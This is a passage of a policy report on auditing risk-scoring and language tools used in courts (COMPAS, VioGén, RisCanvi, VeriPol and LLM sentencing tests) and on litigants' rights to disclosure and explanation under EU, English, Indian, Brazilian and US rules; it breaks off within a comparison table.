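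An auditor with logs can also compare the tool's advice with the judge's decision. High agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because the judge may be deferring to the tool or the tool may be right. The auditor needs a baseline, such as similar cases that judges decided without the tool, or cases in which they recorded a provisional view before seeing its advice.

### COMPAS: two measures of fairness that conflict

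The best-documented audits in criminal justice are of risk-scoring tools, which score people mostly from questionnaires and records and generally do not read text. These audits are still useful precedents for language tools because they show how outsiders obtained data, what they could prove with it and how the tools' owners replied.

COMPAS, made by the US company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica tested it in Broward County, Florida, where judges used it in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method:

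1. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial.
2. They matched these people by name and date of birth to public criminal records. In a sample of 400, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.
3. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count.
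4. They treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and compared the errors for each group.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
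| Of those scored higher risk, share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were therefore almost twice as likely to have a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe defended the scores in a 2016 reply by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, arguing that they had "predictive parity", meaning that a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right whatever the defendant's race. The last row of the table broadly supports this claim.

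Both sides had the arithmetic right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could not both be satisfied in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of higher-risk scores that are correct. For Black defendants, the formula gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 0.45, which matches the table.

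Suppose a tool had the same PPV (0.60) and false negative rate (0.35) for two groups, but the base rate was 51% in the first group and 39% in the second. The false positive rate would be 45% in the first group and 28% in the second. Unless prediction is perfect, a tool cannot equalise all three measures when base rates differ. This limit also applies to a language tool that flags filings as urgent or claims as hopeless.

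An auditor has to say which measure matters for the decision and why. When a score can keep someone in jail, there is a strong case for using the false positive rate, because it measures how often people who could have been released safely are scored as high risk. A judge deciding how much to trust a particular score needs the predictive value. Neither measure shows whether the base rates are fair, because base rates count arrests, which depend partly on where police look.

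*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year data in ProPublica's analysis included too many people who had reoffended. If less than two years had passed since a person's score, the reporters kept that person in the data if they had been rearrested but dropped them if they had not. This error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also inflated the predictive values, but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still held.

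The audit also found that, among defendants with high scores, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, a problem that attracted less attention. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who saw only the word "high" would not know about the difference. Moore and colleagues want tools to state probabilities instead of labels, citing research in which mock jurors given labels like "high risk" greatly overestimated the probabilities those labels represented.

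The dispute's clearest effect was to make the conflict between fairness measures widely known among researchers. Its effect on how Broward County's judges used the scores is harder to trace.

### VioGén: an audit without the owner's data

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the system suggests a risk level, which determines how much police protection the woman gets. Judges can also consider the level when deciding on a restraining order.

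Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, asked the Interior Ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It offered a free, confidential internal audit, but this never went ahead. It then worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse, to audit the VioGén system from outside. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) combined interviews with public data on killings.

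The interviews covered 31 women who had been through the system between 2019 and 2021. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many had to answer it straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About 35% did not know their risk level. The women were recruited through a support network and are not a representative sample. But their accounts suggest that the answers going into the formula may be wrong, a fault that access to the code would not have revealed.

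The data covered 126 women who had reported violence and whose partners or former partners killed them between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 55 had received protection, which Eticas treated as a recall of 44%. Among women with children, 48 of 100 had received protection, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. Eticas concluded that the system systematically gave women without children lower risk scores.

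The data do not support such a firm conclusion. Even if having children made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the auditors compared five characteristics, which made a chance finding more likely. They had records of protection but not VioGén's scores, so the figures partly reflect judges' decisions, as the auditors acknowledged. And because every woman in the data had died, they could not calculate how often VioGén was right about everyone else.

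Later reporting supplied some of the missing scores. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that judicial reviews included the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. The ministry declined to release the levels for all 247 women killed since 2007 after an assessment.

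The score may still have predicted danger, even though 56% of the deaths were among women with a negligible or low rating. About 83% of the active cases in 2024 had one of those ratings. If the proportion was similar in earlier years, women with higher ratings were roughly four times as likely to be killed as the rest. The true difference in danger could be larger, because women with higher ratings also got more protection.

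The ministry replied that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner had committed others. It also said that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. VioGén may have contributed to this drop, but Spain made other changes over those years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads research on gender violence at the ministry, dismissed the Eticas audit in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*: "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" This is a fair criticism of the audit's statistics, but it does little to defend the system, because the ministry had turned down the offer of an audit with access to the data. López-Ossorio also fears that an outside audit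 could endanger the women in the database. A secure research setting, like the one Britain uses for OASys data, would address much of that concern.

Nobody has systematically studied how VioGén's scores affect courts, according to Juan José Medina, a criminologist quoted by the BBC. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused a woman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" VioGén rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a judgment against the state. A judge in Malaga, by contrast, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women rated negligible or low. Logs linking each score to the court's decision would show whether judges more often refuse or grant orders to women with these ratings.

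VioGén has changed since the audit, though it is unclear how much the audit contributed. The ministry introduced VioGén-2 in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The new model drops the "negligible" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. Removing a label does not by itself improve the prediction. Madrid's regional government says that three of four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had a low rating, and has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires.

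### RisCanvi: two audits of the same tool

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of their sentence. Its full version uses 43 risk factors, and a shorter screening version uses ten. The results go into the reports that judges receive about prisoners seeking parole. Catalonia introduced RisCanvi in 2009, and a justice department official confirmed that it had no external audit in its first eleven years, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Two audits appeared in 2024.

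Eticas also did one audit of RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, without inside access. Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* that the auditors interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analysed public data on 3,600 people released in 2015. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* says that prisoners often did not know about the tool or their own risk level, that professionals often did not fully understand how it worked, and that staff changed its results in less than 5% of cases. It concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair enough. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the tool's development, replied that RisCanvi had changed substantially since 2015 and now distinguished between types of reoffending. His reply, like the ministry's on VioGén, points to a limit of outside data, since the owner may have changed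 the tool by the time the public can get the data.

The Catalan justice department commissioned the other audit from Dribia, a data company, and gave the company internal data. Dribia's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) used a statistic called AUC to measure how well the scores ranked people. For reoffending, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC for general reoffending was 0.65 for the full version and 0.68 for the screening version. For self-harm, the figures were 0.80 and 0.85.

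Dribia also counted the errors at the cut-offs then in use. The full version gave a high rating for general reoffending to 6% of people who did not reoffend, and it missed 81% of those who did. The screening version wrongly flagged 31% and missed 40%. It gave no high ratings for breaking the terms of a sentence to people who went on to do so. These figures cover the algorithm alone. In practice, one high rating on the screening version can lead to a full assessment.

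A different cut-off would flag more people who reoffend, but also more who don't. Dribia advised against choosing cut-offs on technical grounds alone. Andrés Pueyo made a similar point to Desmarais, saying that the people in charge can adjust the tool according to which mistakes they are willing to accept. An audit can show what mistakes each cut-off would produce, but someone accountable to the public has to choose the cut-off.

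Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The screening version underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30, and made more mistakes about reoffending by foreigners. The auditors needed access to discover that the software had no documentation, which meant that any change depended on one particular consultant at an outside supplier.

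Dribia recommended publishing the code and documentation, sharing anonymised data with researchers and reporting on accuracy and bias at least every six months. It also trained a newer kind of model on the same risk factors. This model increased the share of reoffenders who received a high rating by about 10 to 20 percentage points, without raising the false positive rate.

The department's account of the audit was more flattering. It told the newspaper Ara that the auditors had found "a robust predictive capacity, comparable to international instruments" (*A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, 2025). Dribia did say that the AUC figures were comparable with those of other tools, but the department's summary left out how many people the cut-offs missed. The audit's own summary is public, so readers can compare the two. The department was also working on a recalibration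 that it hoped to introduce in 2025.

Even a good algorithm helps only if staff run it. A study co-written by Andrés Pueyo found that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid full assessment at the time. Some had only just arrived, and others had assessments that had expired. An audit that checked only the accuracy of completed scores would not have revealed this.

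### LLMs as sentencing judges

The most detailed test of bias in LLMs given a judge's task comes from China. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, wealth or household registration, the judge's age, or whether the trial was broadcast online. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 characteristics. Legal experts helped choose the details, and the team left out cases where a detail could matter in law, as a defendant's occupation may in a bribery case. The researchers then asked 16 models to sentence the defendants.

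They looked at three kinds of problem:

- **Inconsistency** is how often the sentence changed when the detail changed. On average, it did so in more than 15% of judgments, even with the models' randomness setting at its lowest.
- **Bias** is a change that tends to go in one direction. The researchers compared versions of the same judgment, so differences between crimes could not explain the result.
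- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both a man and a woman, and a model gives him 100 and her 200. The model is biased against the woman, but its error is 50 months for each of them, so the inaccuracy is balanced.

Testing many details creates a risk of false alarms. The researchers examined 96 comparisons for each model, so at a 10% threshold even an unbiased model would produce about ten "significant" results. They therefore calculated whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain, and 14 of the 15 models tested at the lowest randomness setting did. The researchers treated the comparisons as independent, which may overstate the certainty if many of them draw on the same judgments.

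Some of the biases matched those that earlier studies had found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, the models generally treated women more leniently. Where household registration mattered, they tended to punish people registered in rural areas more severely. The defendant's wealth produced a significant bias in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did so in only one. The level of the court also affected many models, perhaps because they had learned that higher courts usually hear more serious crimes.

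More accurate models tended to be more biased, possibly because a model that predicts judges' decisions well also reproduces their prejudices. This is a problem for any court that chooses a sentencing tool by its accuracy on past cases. Raising the randomness setting reduced the number of significant biases but made the sentences less consistent, so the noise was probably hiding the bias.

None of the models was close to usable. Their sentences were off by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so the models must often have been far too harsh.

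The inconsistency figure may include changes that came from chance and not from the altered detail, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen even at the lowest setting. A court repeating the audit should run each unaltered judgment several times and subtract that variation. Most of the models tested were small or medium-sized, and they are now old. Newer models in the sample were not significantly less biased than older ones, but this does not show how today's models would do. Hu and colleagues have published a toolkit that others can use to test those models.

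### Language tools in live use

Hu and colleagues tested models on past judgments, and no judge relied on the answers. There seems to be no published independent audit of a language tool that judges were using in live cases, though a little-known one may exist. The nearest example is an assessment of VeriPol, a Spanish police program that read reports of violent robbery and estimated whether they were false.

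VeriPol's developers trained it on 1,122 police reports from 2015, of which 588 were false. The program looked for words more common in one group than the other. "Lawyer" and "insurance" counted towards a false report, and a bus or a number plate towards a true one, according to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025). The police announced an accuracy above 90%. The developers reported that in a 2017 pilot, about 84% of the people whose reports the program marked as false later confessed to lying.

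University of Valencia researchers criticised the tool in September 2024 because the sample was small, there was no protocol for using it, and little information was available about how it worked. They also noted that police officers had written the reports, so the program was analysing an officer's wording and not the complainant's. Predicting outcomes from a judge's write-up of the facts has a similar problem. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, 2025) brings together the university's assessments of VeriPol, VioGén and RisCanvi from a human rights perspective.

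Another problem was that more than half of the training reports were false, while police concluded that only 2,338 (4.7%) of the 49,702 reports they ran through VeriPol in 2019 were false. At that rate, if the program was right about 90% of true reports and 90% of false ones, about seven in ten of the reports it flagged as false would be true. The confessions in the pilot suggest a much better result, but officers who knew the program's result may have questioned those people harder.

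The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, less than a month after the university's report came out. The Interior Ministry said they stopped because the tool was not valid in judicial proceedings. Outsiders still could not check how it had performed. In 2023, Spain's transparency council had ordered the ministry to give Civio technical information about the program, but the ministry sent links to press releases.

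## What litigants and the public are entitled to know

Audits can show how a tool treats thousands of people, but someone with a pending case needs to know whether a tool affected that case and how to challenge it. That person's legal right to this information depends on the country, and often on whether a human made the final decision.

### A secret formula at a sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica tested in Florida, and they put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

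Loomis asked for a new sentencing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret, so nobody could check whether the scores were accurate. The scores described how groups of similar people behave, while a sentence should fit the individual. The formula also took the defendant's sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three complaints. Loomis had seen the scores and could check the answers and criminal records behind them. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals. Even so, it thought a sentence was individualized enough if the judge also weighed other facts. It accepted that including sex could make the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him.

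The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the developer treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin
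- some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- its users must keep monitoring and readjusting it as populations change
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Checking the inputs is useful, but as with OASys, no one can detect bias in the formula from one person's file. ProPublica needed thousands of records to reach its findings on race, which it published only weeks before the ruling.

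Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because they did not show how serious the criticisms were and judges had no means of evaluating the tool. This seems right, since a judge who reads the same five warnings in every report cannot tell how far to discount a particular score. An error rate for people with that score would be more useful.

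The line between considering a score and relying on it is also hard to enforce, because a judge swayed by a score can still list other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

### A refused phone contract

A much smaller dispute in Vienna led to a stronger right. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her finances too weak. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and the firm argued that a full answer would reveal trade secrets.

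The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

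The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires a score of 500 and an applicant has 480. The lender could explain that one missed payment lowered the score by 30 points. The applicant could then show that the payment was on time, or argue that a single late payment should not matter so much.

The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the judges upheld the use of the scores without seeing the formula.

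Oddly, the two rulings mean that a customer refused a cheap phone contract may have a right to an explanation of the score, while a defendant facing prison was left with only general warnings. The difference is partly geographical, but a European defendant might not do much better. The GDPR generally does not cover criminal courts, which come under a separate EU directive. The GDPR's right to an explanation is also tied to automated decisions, and a judge decides the sentence.

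### Explanations that help people object

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) argue in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the right to an explanation should help people challenge a decision and the tool's part in it. They note that the EU court, in CK's case, called this the right's main purpose. But neither the GDPR nor the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, makes clear why the ability to challenge a decision matters, and the reason affects what explanation people should receive.

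Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of procedural justice. On a utilitarian view, objections are valuable because they correct errors, so a court could leave out explanations whose burden outweighed the benefit of preventing mistakes. On a view based on dignity, people deserve a chance to answer the case against them even if the answer changes nothing. On a relational view, the hearing is also valuable in itself, but litigants are members of a community and not only independent reasoners. Metikoš and van Domselaar think the relational view might best protect the right to contest decisions, because it takes into account whether people can use that right in practice.

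They use these theories to approach three practical questions. One is whether an explanation should describe the tool in general or its output in a person's case. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict outcomes but gives users only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on an LLM, sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives specific reasons for each.

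Another question is whether the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the system did, or only plausible. INACIA's reasons are specific, but an LLM wrote them, so they may not match the computation that sorted the case. A litigant who refutes a plausible but unfaithful explanation has not addressed what caused the result. The remaining question is whether a court should choose a simpler, interpretable system even if it is less accurate.

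Current law falls short, in their view. The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. It would apply to a robot judge, but the tools courts adopt mostly assist human judges, as in a Dutch pilot where an LLM helps judges write criminal verdicts. Article 86 of the AI Act covers assistive tools and entitles people to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. But lawmakers added it late, and the Act contains little other procedure beyond a right to complain. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a reasoned judgment and access to the relevant documents a court holds, but no ruling has yet clarified what this means for judges' AI tools.

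The gap in the GDPR may be somewhat narrower than this suggests. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU court treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. A litigant might argue that the same reasoning applies to a judge who nearly always follows a tool's recommendation. But it would be hard to prove that the judge does so without logs of the tool's use, and the EU court might not extend its reasoning to judges. Data protection authorities also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so another judge would have to hear the complaint.

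For many language tools, the most useful explanation may be the output itself. Suppose a tribunal's LLM summarises the file of Dana, the dismissed warehouse worker, and leaves out her complaint about overtime. If she could read the summary before the ruling, she would see the omission without knowing anything about the model. Being told that the tool omits an important fact in 4% of cases would not help her much.

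In a 2024 insurance case, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and published the questions and answers. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) quotes Newsom recommending this "full disclosure" as a best practice and noting that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. The parties in the Dutch solar panel dispute had no such chance to check how the judge had used ChatGPT.

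The main objection to disclosure is that judges need privacy to think. Parties do not see a clerk's memo or a judge's first draft, and judges who had to publish every prompt might avoid trying out ideas they later reject. This is a good reason to keep exploratory drafting private. It is a weaker reason to withhold summaries, chronologies and calculations, because these describe the evidence and the parties are well placed to correct them.

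### What reaches the federal courts

If few people know that a tool affected their case, few will challenge one. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) gives a partial view of what does reach judges. Yu and Hutson searched an official database of US federal court opinions in April 2026 and found 727 with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They read these opinions and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026. The number of such opinions has more than doubled since 2023.

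The researchers developed their categories by hand and had GPT-5 label most of the opinions. On a sample of 50, agreement on the topic was high, with a kappa of 0.86. They calculated the shares of each topic from 469 "relevant cases", not from all 559 opinions. Converted back into counts, the shares are:

| Topic of the dispute | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 28.8% | 135 |
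| AI in legal proceedings | 27.1% | 127 |
| Consumer protection | 18.3% | 86 |
| Data protection | 9.2% | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 8.1% | 38 |
| Discrimination and bias | 4.7% | 22 |
| Competition | 3.8% | 18 |

The 127 opinions on legal proceedings are the most relevant here, but that category could include a lawyer's chatbot as well as a court's own software, so the count does not measure how often people challenge tools that judges use.

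Companies were the defendants in 77.5% of the other 342 cases, and government bodies in only 7.0% (24 cases). Yu and Hutson conclude that federal rulings depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing laws recognise. Judges mostly apply older law on matters such as patents and unfair business practices.

The study does not show that government tools cause few problems, because it covers written federal opinions and state courts handle most American criminal cases. *Loomis*, a state case, is therefore outside the sample. The study also misses a dispute if the parties settle, if the judge describes the software without using the words "artificial intelligence", or if the person affected never learns about the tool. Individual lawsuits work best when an institution already has a duty to tell people which tools it uses.

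### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places such duties on both suppliers and courts. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A clear example, according to Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, is a tool that predicts outcomes to support decisions in criminal courts.

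Purely administrative tools are exempt if they do not affect how a court decides individual cases. Recital 61, an explanatory passage that Corbo quotes, gives communication between staff and the anonymising of rulings as examples. France's tool for hiding names in published rulings would probably be exempt, while a research tool that interprets precedents would not.

Tools that write summaries are harder to classify. Article 6(3) also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. A supplier could argue that a summary only prepares the judge to read the file, but if the judge reads the summary instead, the summary can change the result. The supplier makes the first assessment of its own product and has a reason to prefer the reading with fewer duties.

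General-purpose chatbots create another difficulty, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT specifically for interpreting evidence in court. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal interpretation might therefore have to document a model it did not build. It is less clear what happens when one judge tries the chatbot on one case.

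The supplier of a high-risk court tool must manage its risks, test it and register it in a public EU database. The supplier must also keep technical documentation that describes the training data, including how people labelled it. A court that uses the tool must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the tool helps to make decisions about them. Courts that count as public bodies must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights, and the database must include a summary of that assessment.

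The supplier of a court tool checks its own compliance, a procedure the Act calls internal control. No independent body has to test the tool first. National regulators can investigate later. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documents and, if these are not enough, request a technical test. Regulators may not interfere with judges' independence while doing this.

People can complain to a regulator, and a supplier that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The Act does not automatically reopen a case decided with a faulty tool, so a litigant would still need to appeal under national law.

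The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies when someone makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. A judge could argue that the decision was based on the case file and that the tool only helped to find things in it. If courts accept that argument too easily, the right will be weakest for the assistive tools that Metikoš and van Domselaar want it to cover.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting amendment moved the date for court tools to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the postponed classification rules, so litigants probably cannot use it before then either. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

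### England and Wales: judges govern their own tools

The judiciary in England and Wales has written its own policy, a position statement that Sir Colin Birss issued in October 2026 as the lead judge for AI. It applies to senior judges working with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Birss was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls in November.

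Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access switched off. AI may not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, as Scottish Legal News reports. A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge assesses legal, ethical, security and data protection questions before anyone introduces a new tool or use. Satterthwaite recommends this kind of judicial control.

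The responsible judge must approve every output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable", according to the statement quoted by Rose. The statement also promises evaluation and transparency. These promises concern how the judiciary will behave and do not by themselves give a litigant the right to see a summary or a test result.

The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which sets out the risks of AI and ways to reduce them. The guidance does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so the tax judge who disclosed using Copilot in *VP Evans v HMRC* told the parties more than it requires.

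Witnesses may soon have to be more open than judges about using AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Strictness makes sense here because a chatbot can replace a witness's own memory with more persuasive wording. The other side can at least cross-examine a witness, but it has no similar way to test the tool that summarised the statement for the judge.

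### India's draft rules

India's proposals are far more detailed. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would cover every court and tribunal in the country. The court published the draft in June and accepted comments until 15 July. The rules were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi-language news site Jagran. Even after adoption, the chief justice of each High Court would decide when the rules take effect in that court's jurisdiction, so litigants in neighbouring states could have different rights for a while.

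The draft favours AI in general but bans some uses. Courts could not use AI to predict the outcome of a dispute, score anyone's risk of reoffending or absconding, or judge whether a witness is credible. A COMPAS score like the one in Loomis's report would therefore be illegal, even with warnings attached.

A court would have to tell the parties when a tool "materially assists" with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that may affect their proceedings. The duty covers all permitted uses, including transcription, translation and research. This is much stronger than the English position, but it could produce so many routine notices that people stop reading them, as with the *Loomis* warnings. A useful notice would identify the tool and what it did, and attach any output that describes the evidence.

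The draft also bans unexplainable systems wherever they could materially affect someone's rights or liberty. It treats a system as explainable if the system can give an understandable account of its reasoning on request. An LLM can always produce such an account, but the account may not reflect how the LLM reached its output. Read literally, the test could admit the opaque systems it seems designed to exclude. The draft could fix this by requiring evidence that the explanation matches what the system did.

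The responsible authority would need an assessment of a tool's purpose, training data, risks of bias and error, and security before approving it. Each court would keep a register of its tools, suppliers, assessments, audits and incidents. It could publish the register on its website, subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security. High Courts would also have to publish yearly reports summarising the tools in use, audit results and any incidents.

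The draft calls for audits at least once a year, but only "in-house". It forbids sharing source code, algorithms or datasets with any third party for an audit outside the court's premises. This protects sealed files and security. Contracts with suppliers would have to let the court's own AI office inspect the systems. But under this arrangement, the people who approve the tools would also supervise the auditors, and outsiders would see a summary written by the courts that they could not check.

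The remedy is narrower than the duties. Someone harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that used the tool, and that court would hear them and make whatever order it thought fit. The remedy would not clearly apply if a court failed to give notice of a permitted tool. The draft leaves other legal remedies open, so the person could still bring an ordinary appeal, but they would first have to find out that the court had used the tool.

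Lawyers have objected to a different part of the plan, which would require parties and their lawyers to file a declaration whenever AI helped to prepare a document. Choudhury reports in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* that an association of Supreme Court advocates wants this requirement dropped and AI introduced into the courts in phases. The association also asks for stronger data protection and more places for advocates in the bodies that would govern the tools. Having more advocates in these bodies might help litigants too, since judges would otherwise hold most of the decisive positions.

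### Brazil's binding rules and UNESCO's advice

Brazil already has binding rules on AI in courts. Its National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025, and the resolution took effect that July. Courts must register their AI systems on a national platform called Sinapses, classify each system as high-risk or low-risk, and assess the impact of the high-risk ones.

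When generative AI helps to draft a ruling, the judge may choose whether to mention it in the text. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This compromise preserves evidence even if judges stay silent for fear of criticism. But the internal record gives the losing party no notice while it can still appeal, when the information would be most useful.

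Brazil's resolution generally treats drafting help as low-risk if the judge supervises it and finalises the text, so it relies heavily on the judge's review. The EU's list could classify the same tool as high-risk if it helps the judge interpret facts or law.

The resolution requires that people be able to audit or monitor systems in proportion to their impact, but it does not require unrestricted access to source code. A court that finds discriminatory bias in a tool and cannot remove it must stop using the tool. This is a more direct remedy than a fine, though it helps future litigants more than those whose cases have already ended.

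UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. Their 15 principles include transparency, auditability, human oversight and people's ability to contest decisions. The guidelines are advisory. They may be most useful in countries without their own rules, where a judge or a campaign group can cite them when asking what a court's software does.

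### The stalled American rule

Officials in the US federal judiciary are moving towards shelving their attempt to write rules for AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The move comes amid worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, released for public comment in August 2025, would apply to parties who want to use machine-generated evidence in federal court without an expert witness. They would have to meet the reliability standard that applies to experts, including sufficient data and reliable methods, and judges could exclude evidence that failed it. The rule would not regulate judges' own tools, so it would help someone challenge an opponent's software but not a summary that the judge had generated in chambers.

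### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026. The EU duties it lists do not yet apply, and the Indian and American entries are proposals.

| Rules and status | Must the court disclose use? | Must it register the tool? | Must someone test it, and who? | Are the results public? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, for court tools from December 2027 | Yes, if a high-risk tool helps to make decisions about people | Yes, in a public EU database | Yes, the supplier | Basic facts and a summary of the rights assessment, but not full test results | Complaint to a regulator, possible fines |
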